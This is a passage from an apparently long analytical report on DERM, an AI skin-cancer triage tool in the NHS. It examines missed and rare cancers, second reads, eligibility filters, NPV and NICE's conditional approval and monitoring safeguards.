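The way DERM chooses a label helps explain this. Marsden and colleagues report that in the version used in DERM-003, the confidence scores for all classes add up to one, as in the softmax example. But a cancer needs only to pass its own threshold to become the label, even if a harmless class scores much higher. The invented Merkel cell carcinoma in that example scored 91% for "vascular lesion" and 2.7% for SCC. The patient would see a dermatologist if the SCC threshold were 2%, but the result would be "benign" if every cancer threshold were 5%.

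Low thresholds thus protect some patients with unlisted cancers by accident. This protection may shrink as the software improves, because a version that clears more harmless lesions may also clear more unfamiliar tumours. Version B flagged only 27% of harmless lesions. It caught all three of its rare cancers, but a program that misses half of such cancers would still catch all three one time in eight.

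Researchers would need roughly 200 rare cancers to measure a miss rate of about 15% to within five percentage points. If rare cancers were as common as in Birmingham and West Suffolk, that would require about 88,000 lesions with known outcomes. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DERM had assessed more than 60,000 lesions in the NHS, and many more trusts use it now. Skin Analytics and the hospitals could probably make the estimate much more precise by pooling their existing pathology results and publishing DERM's label for each rare type.

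### What the second read caught

At both trusts, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every patient whom DERM would have discharged. These second reads are the most direct evidence about lesions that DERM wrongly classified as benign. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the Department of Health and Social Care, reports the same kind of data from four NHS sites.

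An independent study from Manchester adds a third group. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM handled at their hospital, starting in November 2024. Of these, 711 went straight to a dermatologist in person. A remote dermatologist reviewed the other 519. DERM could not analyse the images of 208 of them, and had recommended the remaining 311 for discharge.

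| Setting | Proposed discharges | Overturned by the second read | Cancers then found | Reviews per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trusts, version A | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 130 |
| Two trusts, version B | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | – |
| Four-site evaluation | About 2,090 | 754 (36%) | 7 | About 300 |
| Manchester | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 78 |

The overturn rates are high everywhere, from 36% to 49% at the two trusts taken separately. Most patients whose DERM result was overturned did not have cancer. In the four-site evaluation, hospital dermatologists discharged 41% of these patients after their own review. A cautious second reader therefore uses up much of the time DERM saves.

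Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read. They state in their discussion that 1.2% of the patients overturned under version A had cancer, but their counts, 12 of 583, give 2.1%. For version B, their conclusion depends on finding no cancers among 734 overturned patients, but these are the patients whose biopsies may have been outstanding.

Chance is unlikely to explain why Manchester had four missed cancers and the earlier study had none. If wrong benign results were equally common in both places, all four would occur in the smaller Manchester group only about once in 2,000 times. Plausible reasons for the difference include different patients, different thresholds chosen by the hospitals, and unfinished biopsies in the earlier study.

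Whether four cancers in 311 justify the reviews depends on how much harm each miss would do. In the earlier example, one missed cancer counted as much as 200 reviews. By that measure, the second read was worthwhile in Manchester and with version A, but not in the four-site evaluation. Three of Manchester's four cancers were BCCs, as were most of the seven in NIHR ARC KSS's summary, and a late BCC usually does far less harm than a late melanoma. The four-site evaluation's economic model found that costs and health effects were slightly better at every site without the second read, although these results were reported as mostly inconclusive. NICE cites an estimate that a human review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers, that means about one missed cancer instead of three.

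### Which misses a detector could have caught

Earnshaw and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.3% (90.5–98.1%) for DERM and 88.5% (82.3–93.2%) for dermatologists on the 353 of the 1,230 lesions that doctors biopsied. On these lesions, DERM's specificity was 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. For the 318 biopsied lesions that had gone to a clinic without a remote review, DERM named the exact disease 28.6% of the time and the dermatologists 61.6%. The dermatologists' sensitivity is based only on the first diagnosis on the request form, although they had been worried enough about every one of these lesions to order a biopsy.

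The percentages imply about 148 cancers. DERM labelled four of these benign, three actinic keratosis and the rest cancer. The three patients with the actinic keratosis label, one of whom had an invasive melanoma, did see a dermatologist, but they might have waited longer at a hospital that gave this label low priority.

The table sets these seven beside the three rare cancers labelled benign in Thomas and colleagues' study.

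| Cancer | Cases | DERM's label | Does DERM have a class for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCC | 3 | Benign | Yes |
| SCC | 1 | Benign | Yes |
| BCC | 2 | Actinic keratosis | Yes |
| Invasive melanoma | 1 | Actinic keratosis | Yes |
| Melanoma beneath normal-looking skin | 2 | Benign | Yes, but nothing shows on the surface |
| Marginal zone lymphoma | 1 | Benign | No |

Only the lymphoma is the kind of case OOD detection is designed for. All seven Manchester cancers were common types with thousands of training images in public collections. A detector might have flagged one of them if it looked odd, but Earnshaw and colleagues don't describe the pictures. Lowering thresholds or deferring doubtful cases would be more promising, since deferral roughly halved the number of missed known cancers in Khan and Ahmad's experiment.

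The photographs of the two deep deposits showed no sign of the tumour. A detector could in principle flag them as images without a lesion. A better safeguard is for someone to feel the lump, or ask whether the patient has had melanoma before, and refer the patient to a doctor instead of for photography.

A detector could easily have missed even the lymphoma, because detectors set to pass 95% of known skin diseases usually accept most unfamiliar ones too. Version A labelled about 1,700 lesions benign. A detector that flagged 5% of them would have sent about 85 more to a dermatologist and, at best, found one known lymphoma. That is a small extra workload, comparable to the number of second reads per cancer found. The benefit would also be small, and the detector would still miss the common cancers, which made up most of the known misses.

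This count is itself biased, because doctors found these ten cancers through examination or biopsy. The table would not include an unlisted cancer that both DERM and the second reader classified as harmless.

### Eligibility rules as a hand-made filter

DERM has no published OOD detector for unfamiliar diseases, but the NHS pathway has a human substitute. Before DERM sees a picture, a photographer or healthcare assistant decides whether the lesion is suitable. Thomas and colleagues list the rules. Staff should not use DERM for:

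- patients under 18, or with more than three suspicious lesions
- rashes, infections and other conditions that are not potentially cancer
- open, ulcerated lesions
- lesions wider than the lens, about 15 mm
- lesions under a nail, on the palms, soles or genitals, or on moist surfaces such as the lips
- lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars
- lesions that a doctor has already biopsied.

Most of these rules exclude pictures that differ from the training data, as an OOD detector would, using facts that a person can easily check, such as the lesion's location and size. The excluded patients go to a dermatologist, which is what abstention is meant to achieve.

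In Birmingham and West Suffolk, 24.7% of patients never had a DERM assessment, either because the filter excluded them or for technical reasons. Anderson and colleagues criticise the study for not reporting the two groups separately. The software's own image check removes far fewer. In DERM-005, it rejected six of 843 dermoscopic pictures (0.7%).

The excluded lesions can be unusually dangerous. The main analysis of DERM-005 left out 9% of all lesions (78 of 867) but 25% of melanomas and SCCs (seven of 28). Those seven were too large, lay on a scar or had no usable picture. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, an independent University of York review for NICE, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) rate all the DERM studies at high risk of bias because of such exclusions. They put the share excluded at 15.6% to 27.4% in the studies that reported it, and think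 the exclusions probably make DERM look considerably better. The published accuracy therefore applies only to patients whose lesions were not excluded.

The filter checks only site, size and surface, so it would stop a large or ulcerated Merkel cell carcinoma but let through a small, smooth one on the cheek. The rule about rashes is harder to apply because staff have to make part of the diagnosis. If they mistake an early skin lymphoma for eczema, the patient leaves the DERM route and goes to a doctor, which is safe. If they take it for a suspicious growth, DERM has to classify it using labels that do not include lymphoma.

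Staff mistakenly let the two deep melanomas through to DERM, and an audit at the same trusts found pictures taken with an unapproved dermatoscope. Even the trials analysed ineligible lesions: a 20 mm lesion in DERM-003, which had a 15 mm limit, and a genital lesion in DERM-005, which excluded genital lesions. No study reports how often staff wrongly accept a lesion. If they had wrongly accepted 2% of the 3,575 patients without a DERM assessment, about 70 more people would have had a result from software not validated for their kind of lesion.

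The filter also affects people with darker skin more. Thomas and colleagues note that melanoma in this group is most likely on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, which DERM may not assess. Patients with lesions at these sites can still see a dermatologist but do not benefit from the faster route.

### What a high NPV can hide

Supporters of autonomous use often quote negative predictive value (NPV), which is high even for a poor program when cancer is uncommon. Because 6% of patients referred urgently have cancer, a hospital that discharged patients at random would have an NPV of 94%.

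Walton and colleagues analysed results from Birmingham and London supplied by Skin Analytics. DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer was 96.1% (95.4–96.8%) and its specificity was 65.4% (64.7–66.1%). The table shows outcomes for 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of them cancers, at that specificity and different sensitivities.

| How the hospital chooses whom to discharge | Cancers discharged | NPV |
|---|---|---|
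| 617 patients at random | 37 | 94.0% |
| Program with 50% sensitivity | 30 | 95.3% |
| Program with 80% sensitivity | 12 | 98.1% |
| Program with 96.1% sensitivity | 2 | 99.6% |

A program that missed half of all cancers would still have an NPV above 95%, so DERM is better compared with random discharge. It does well by that measure, since it would avoid about 35 of the 37 wrong discharges that random discharge would cause.

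In the data that Walton and colleagues used, cancer prevalence was above 6%. They estimate that with autonomous use, DERM would discharge 52.3% of lesions, and that 0.8% of all lesions would be cancers wrongly discharged. About one in 65 discharged lesions would therefore be a cancer, which gives an NPV of 98.5%. Most of these missed cancers would be BCCs. Missed melanomas and SCCs would make up about 0.2% of all lesions, or about one in 260 of those discharged.

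The most quoted NPV is for melanoma alone. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health, gives DERM an NPV of 99.8% for melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients face to face. According to Edge Health's overview, the analysis covered 33,693 lesions, of which 835 (2.5%) were melanomas, so discharging lesions at random would give an NPV of 97.5%. DERM is clearly much better than that. But in an NPV for melanoma, discharging a patient with any other disease counts as a correct result, even if that disease is Merkel cell carcinoma or SCC.

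Negative predictive value (NPV) is almost useless for rare cancers. Only 19 of the 8,571 lesions in Birmingham and West Suffolk were rare cancers, so a program that called every lesion benign would have an NPV of 99.8% for them.

### Patients nobody checked again

A biopsy determines whether a referred lesion is cancer, but patients discharged after a benign result usually have no further test. The studies count their lesions as benign because DERM and a dermatologist both classified them that way, so they would record a cancer that both missed as a correct discharge.

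A few undetected cancers would noticeably change the results. Version B referred all 248 known cancers, and the second reader agreed with it to discharge about 1,050 patients. If 1% of those discharged patients, or about ten people, had an undetected cancer, version B's sensitivity would fall from 100% to about 96%.

Researchers checked for missed cancers by looking for discharged patients who came back. Thomas and colleagues found no patients who had been discharged by either version and later returned to the pathway with cancer in the same lesion, and the four-site evaluation found no wrong discharges among patients returning within six months. These findings are reassuring about fast-growing tumours but are weaker evidence about BCC, which can grow slowly for years. This method can also miss people who move away, go to another hospital or never return because they trust the result. Matching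 discharged patients to cancer registrations two or three years later would address most of these limitations.

Doctors' decisions also led to late diagnoses. Four patients seen in Birmingham in the months before the study later returned with the same lesion and were found to have cancer, two of them melanoma. DERM had either referred these lesions to the hospital's dermatologists or not assessed them because the rules excluded them, so it had not discharged any of the four patients.

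If hospitals drop the second read without replacing it, there will be less evidence about missed cancers. Skin Analytics reports that Chelsea and Westminster now discharges patients with benign results without clinical review. Missed cancers that a second reader would have noticed within two days will be found there only if patients return or someone audits the results. Manufacturers must report certain incidents to the regulator, but they can report a missed cancer only if someone connects the new diagnosis with the old benign result.

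Much of the research also comes from Skin Analytics, which sells the software. Two of its employees wrote the first draft of the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, and the company collected the data as part of its duty to monitor its product. It also worked with the dermatologists who did the second reads. This doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but the company has an interest in how researchers define a harmless lesion, when they stop collecting biopsy results and how confidently they recommend autonomous use. Outside experts disagree with the paper on these points. The York reviewers were independent, but most of their data came from Skin Analytics. Manchester's study is the most independent of those described here, but it covers only three months at one hospital.

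### How often people miss melanoma

DERM's misses should be compared with those of dermatologists working from photographs, who also miss cancers. *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma* (López-Pardo Rico, Ginarte Val and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies that measured accuracy. Sensitivity ranged from 6.8% to 100%, but the lowest figure was for an automated phone app, not a person.

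Among human readers, the lowest sensitivity was 66.7%, in a study that used ordinary photographs and counted only the first diagnosis. It rose to 93.3% when the researchers also counted the alternatives that the readers had listed. In another study without dermoscopy, a remote dermatologist caught 98.1% of melanomas but cleared only 30.4% of the other lesions. The readers with dermoscopic pictures mostly did better:

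| Study | Sensitivity for melanoma | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Tan, 2010 (two readers) | 93.3% and 100% | 98.4–100% |
| Congalton, 2015 | 96% | 62% |
| Fazil Jaber, 2023 | 75% | 83.9% |
| Koop, 2023 | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Gafoor, 2024 (patients took the pictures) | 100% | 89% |
| Zazo, 2024 | 98.9% | Not given |

DERM labelled 241 of the 249 melanomas in Birmingham and West Suffolk as melanoma (96.8%), which is within the range of these readers. The comparison is rough because the studies had different patients and confirmed the diagnosis in different ways. López-Pardo Rico and colleagues found the results too varied to combine into one average.

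The review covers only melanoma, so it gives no human figure to compare with DERM's 3 misses in 19 rare cancers. Dermatologists have an advantage with these tumours because they can refer a lesion they don't recognise, but they don't always do so. In the 2019 challenge, they put about three in four unfamiliar lesions into a known class. A fair comparison would test DERM and dermatologists on the same rare cancers, mixed with ordinary referrals, give the dermatologists the patients' histories, and count how many patients with rare cancers each would discharge.

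## What regulators require and what patients say

When NICE first assessed DERM, it had the two trials and the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, and it judged the evidence too weak for routine use. Nine months later it approved the software with conditions. The conditions deal with missed cancers in general and with darker skin, but not with diseases missing from the training data.

### From "more research" to conditional approval

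In draft guidance from August 2024, NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM. Until then, hospitals would have to pay for it with company, research or other non-core funding. The committee worried about missed cancers. In the company's own data, DERM had a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma, which the committee took to mean that it could wrongly discharge one in 20 patients with melanoma. A second read would lower that risk, but the committee was unsure whether DERM would then save dermatologists any time.

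The consultation drew 191 numbered comments. Skin Analytics objected that the draft treated doctors as if they never missed a melanoma, and cited a review that found in-person dermoscopy to be 92% sensitive. NHS England asked NICE to recommend DERM conditionally while hospitals collected data. The British Association of Dermatologists wanted substantially more evidence before anyone removed the second read.

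Objectors took the case to a resolution panel, which checks whether NICE has followed its own process. The panel noted that the committee had already accepted that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist, that it could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists, and that hospitals had ways to limit the risks. The panel decided that these findings should have led to a recommendation under the rules for early assessments. NICE amended its guidance and published it on May 1, 2025.

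The panel therefore judged the committee's findings by a different standard and did not resolve the committee's doubts. The central finding, that DERM would not miss more cancers, also covers all skin cancers together, so it provides little evidence about the rare ones.

### The safeguards and who carries them out

The guidance lets hospitals pay for DERM from core NHS funds for three years. In return, NICE sets these safeguards:

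- A clinician reviews the case of every patient with black or brown skin.
- DERM's performance is under regular monitoring.
- Hospitals use extra protocols "when necessary", such as a second read for other patients or local oversight within a national framework. The committee also suggested safety-net protocols to prevent missed or delayed diagnoses.
- Skin Analytics collects evidence for three years and confirms each year that the work is on track. NICE can withdraw the guidance if it is not.

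The first safeguard reflects a shortage of data on skin types V and VI. Skin Analytics told NICE that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on these skin types and caught all 27 cancers among them, but with only 27 cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 87%. The company says its platform can send these patients to a clinician automatically and that they make up 2% to 4% of the total, so the safeguard adds little to clinicians' workload.

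For everyone else, a second read is optional. The monitoring is also less independent than the list suggests. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* says that Skin Analytics, which sells DERM, must both collect the evidence and monitor performance, and that hospitals need not do either unless they agree to. NHS England has set up an independent data oversight group, which should help, but Skin Analytics remains responsible for finding DERM's failures.

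*Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, by DERM's maker Skin Analytics, describes NICE's safeguards as guidance that hospitals can consider locally. It argues that DERM's performance "is not in question" because the software is certified as class III, the highest risk class for medical devices in Europe. However, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) considers the current evidence insufficient to fully recommend the technology for routine NHS practice.

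NICE's recommendation covers only adults whom a GP has already referred urgently, so people who use the newer version of the software to check their own skin have none of these safeguards unless someone else provides them.

### What changed in March 2026

In March 2026, NICE kept its recommendations but revised the list of evidence it wants. The original plan classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of ordinary teledermatology as essential, meaning the committee could not approve DERM permanently without it. The revised plan classes the comparison as supporting evidence. NICE now rates the existing evidence as "good indirect evidence".

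Evidence of DERM's effect on workload, waiting times and costs remains essential, as does evidence of its accuracy on skin types V and VI. The revision also asks for separate data on autonomous use and on use with a second read, which is an improvement because the two sets of results measure different things. But DERM could now gain permanent approval without a study that directly compares how many cancers it and remote dermatologists miss.

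The three years end in 2028, which adds some pressure because the government's 10-year health plan, as Skin Analytics quotes it, expects AI triage to be standard practice in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, "subject to NICE approval".

### What nobody has to test

The table sets out what NICE's guidance, its evidence plan and NHS England's published response ask for.

| Evidence or feature | Do the documents ask for it? |
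|---|---|
| A test on diseases missing from DERM's training data | No |
| An OOD detector, or a result meaning "none of these" | No |
| A separate miss rate for rare cancers | No |
| Accuracy on skin types V and VI | Yes, as essential evidence |
| Share of lesions that DERM can assess | Yes, as essential evidence |
| Accuracy compared with teledermatology | Yes, as supporting evidence since March 2026 |
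| Type of lesion | Yes, with melanoma and SCC as the examples |
| Cases where DERM and NHS clinicians disagree | Yes, ideally with the reasons |

Skin Analytics could meet every one of these conditions without measuring how DERM handles a cancer outside its list.

The items in the last two rows could still provide some of the missing evidence. If the company records the exact diagnosis of every cancer, it can calculate a miss rate for rare types from those records. NICE also names the national cancer registry as a possible source of data, so the plan already allows researchers to look up what happened to discharged patients.

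NICE suggests tracking disagreement between clinicians and DERM over time as a check on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. This works less well once a hospital drops the second read and uses DERM autonomously. No clinician then gives an opinion on the lesions DERM calls benign, where a wrong result puts patients at greatest risk, so the only disagreements left to record are about lesions it has flagged.

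NHS England told NICE that the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, also requires the company to send hospitals regular performance reports, but these have the same gap.

### "Benign" as a diagnosis

NICE's clinical experts worried that because DERM has a short list of benign labels, patients with a harmless condition not on the list would have to join the queue for a routine appointment. In July 2024 that queue held 441,000 people, and 63% of patients were being seen within the 18-week target. The experts also doubted that moving patients from one dermatology queue to another would save dermatologists much time.

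The British Association of Dermatologists asked NICE whether people would accept the word "benign" or go back to a doctor to find out what they had. The committee's lay members similarly worried that patients would not trust a result from software alone and would return to their GP.

NHS England pointed out that DERM can name the benign condition, but that many hospitals had chosen not to use this function, which left patients with little information. It planned to encourage hospitals to use the function. A name is more helpful to patients than "benign" if their condition is one DERM can name, but otherwise the function could give them a specific wrong name, which may be more convincing than a vague one.

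### One comment about rare cancers

None of the 191 comments objected that DERM might miss rare cancers. The only comment to mention rare cancers came from a clinician who supported the software. Their hospital had used it on more than 12,000 patients since April 2022. The clinician compared the cancers that DERM had missed with those missed or diagnosed late on the hospital's other routes over the previous eight months.

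| Cancer | Missed by DERM, more than two years | Missed or late on other routes, eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 2 | 6 |
| Melanoma confined to the top layer of skin | 1 | 5 |
| SCC | 2 | 4 |
| Rare cancers | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 18 |

The three rare cancers on the other routes were an angiosarcoma (a cancer of blood vessels), a sebaceous carcinoma (a cancer of oil glands) and a Merkel cell carcinoma that had already spread.

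Doctors miss these tumours too, but the comparison cannot show which route is safer, because the clinician called the second list anecdotal and did not say how many patients it was drawn from. The routes in that list may also accept lesions that DERM's rules exclude, and the list includes late diagnoses as well as missed ones.

Rare types made up one in six of the cancers on both lists, although they account for only about one in 125 skin cancers. Part of the gap is because neither list includes BCC, the most common skin cancer, and the numbers are very small. Even so, they suggest that rare cancers cause a disproportionate share of the serious misses, regardless of who does the checking.

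### Local confidence and its limits

NHS England softened its position between the consultation and the final guidance. In its consultation comments, it proposed a human review at every site while hospitals gathered data nationally, until the main stakeholders agreed that autonomous use was safe. In its published response, it only advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read, and lets each hospital decide when it has enough local confidence to stop the second reads. NHS England is firmer there about informed consent and about the second read for patients with black or brown skin.

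Skin Analytics describes updated advice from December 2025 as a recommendation that hospitals move to autonomous use, but the sentence it quotes only permits the move. NHS England uses the same permissive wording in its response.

A trial period with a second read is a good way to find local problems. Staff are learning to take sharp pictures and apply the exclusion rules, and they make mistakes often enough for these to show up within weeks. Missed rare cancers are much less frequent. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM labelled three rare cancers benign among 8,571 lesions, or about one in 2,900. At that rate, a hospital that double-checked its first 1,000 lesions would have a 70% chance of seeing no such case. The hospital could then be confident in its photography and eligibility checks, but it would have learned almost nothing about how DERM handles unseen conditions.

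The 18 trusts in the South East, where DERM was going live in autumn 2026, face this decision on a much larger scale. If the region has about 7 million adults and NICE's average referral rate for England applies, these trusts receive about 84,000 urgent referrals a year, and DERM can assess roughly 63,000 of them. At the Birmingham and West Suffolk rate, it would label about 22 rare cancers as benign each year. Leaving out the two melanoma deposits that staff should have excluded reduces the estimate to about seven. Both figures are rough because they rest on three cases and an older version of the software. Even so, if the 18 trusts pooled their results, a year of use might be enough to reveal a pattern that a single hospital could not detect.

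### What patients have been asked

The independent evaluation of DERM at four NHS sites surveyed 478 people and interviewed 21 patients and 18 staff. Most participants rated the service good or very good, and patients particularly valued being seen quickly. Complaints were generally about communication, such as confusing letters or appointments nobody had told patients about.

This is weaker evidence about autonomous use, because staff had generally told the patients that a dermatologist would also look at their pictures, and for some patients that was important to accepting the software. NIHR ARC KSS's summary of the evaluation reports that this second read reassured patients and staff, and that some staff did not want to remove it at that stage.

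The best evidence of patients' views on autonomous use is the consent rate at one trust where DERM discharged patients without a second read. NHS England told NICE that 99.95% had agreed to this, so about one patient in 2,000 refused. Strong opposition would have produced more refusals. But patients who refused had to join a waiting list for a dermatologist, in person or remotely, so some who agreed may have preferred a quick check by a person, which was not on offer. Consent also depends on understanding, and a clinician at another hospital reported that many patients arrived unclear about the process despite good leaflets.

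NICE found that people offered DERM generally supported the use of AI in their assessment, but many wanted a face-to-face appointment as well. The committee's lay members preferred to have a doctor examine a suspicious lesion and were uneasy about software working alone. But a clinician whose hospital had used DERM on 12,000 patients reported that most people in its surveys had no preference between a face-to-face assessment and a computer. One member of the public wrote that a face-to-face appointment could take six weeks locally and that they would always choose DERM within a week instead.

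These answers are compatible. People want a fast result and would like a person involved, and which matters more to them depends on the wait. NICE's documents describe no survey or interview in which patients were asked what they would accept if they knew that the software could not name some cancers. NICE wants patients to be told about waiting times and how DERM performs compared with dermatologists, but they would not learn from a single accuracy figure that DERM can name only the conditions on a fixed list.

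### The price of a person's opinion

DERM costs £30 per referral, and a second read by the company's dermatologist costs £17, according to NICE. The shortage of dermatologists is a bigger obstacle to second reads than the price. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, which would have been about 229,000 of the 762,400 urgent referrals in England in 2024/25. The NHS in England had 659 consultant dermatologists, according to a 2021 national report. If they shared the second reads of discharged cases equally, each would have about seven a week.

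Seven sets of photographs a week is a modest load. Overturned discharges would add more work. At the four-site evaluation's rate of 36%, dermatologists would have about 82,000 more cases to assess each year.

Skin Analytics estimates that for every 10,000 urgent referrals, autonomous use saves about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 in second reads. At £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 reads, so the company assumes that about a quarter of second reads lead to an appointment. That is about the overturn rate in Manchester and lower than the rates elsewhere, so the estimate of time saved does not look exaggerated.

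Dermatologists could use those appointments to see patients on non-urgent routes instead of rechecking harmless lesions. According to Skin Analytics, these patients may wait up to a year, and a third of melanomas and SCCs are found among them. This is the best argument for autonomous use, and it concerns safety as well as cost. However, NICE still considers it unclear whether DERM frees up time across dermatology as a whole, so the effect on workload is on the list of essential evidence.

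Abstention would cost much less than a full second read. If an OOD detector referred 5% of the 3,500 proposed discharges to a dermatologist, the reviews would cost about £3,000 instead of £60,000, and at the company's rate they would lead to about 45 appointments instead of 900. However, in tests on skin images, detectors set to accept 95% of known diseases have missed most of the diseases withheld from training. A detector would also do little for patients who want a person to look at their pictures, since 95% of those discharged would still get a result from software alone.

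Hospitals could meet that wish by giving a second read to any patient who asks for one, without sending them back to the waiting list. If one in five of the patients due for discharge asked, the reads would cost about £12,000 per 10,000 referrals. The share who asked would also be better evidence of what patients want than a consent rate of 99.95%, because patients could refuse to be assessed by the software alone without waiting longer.
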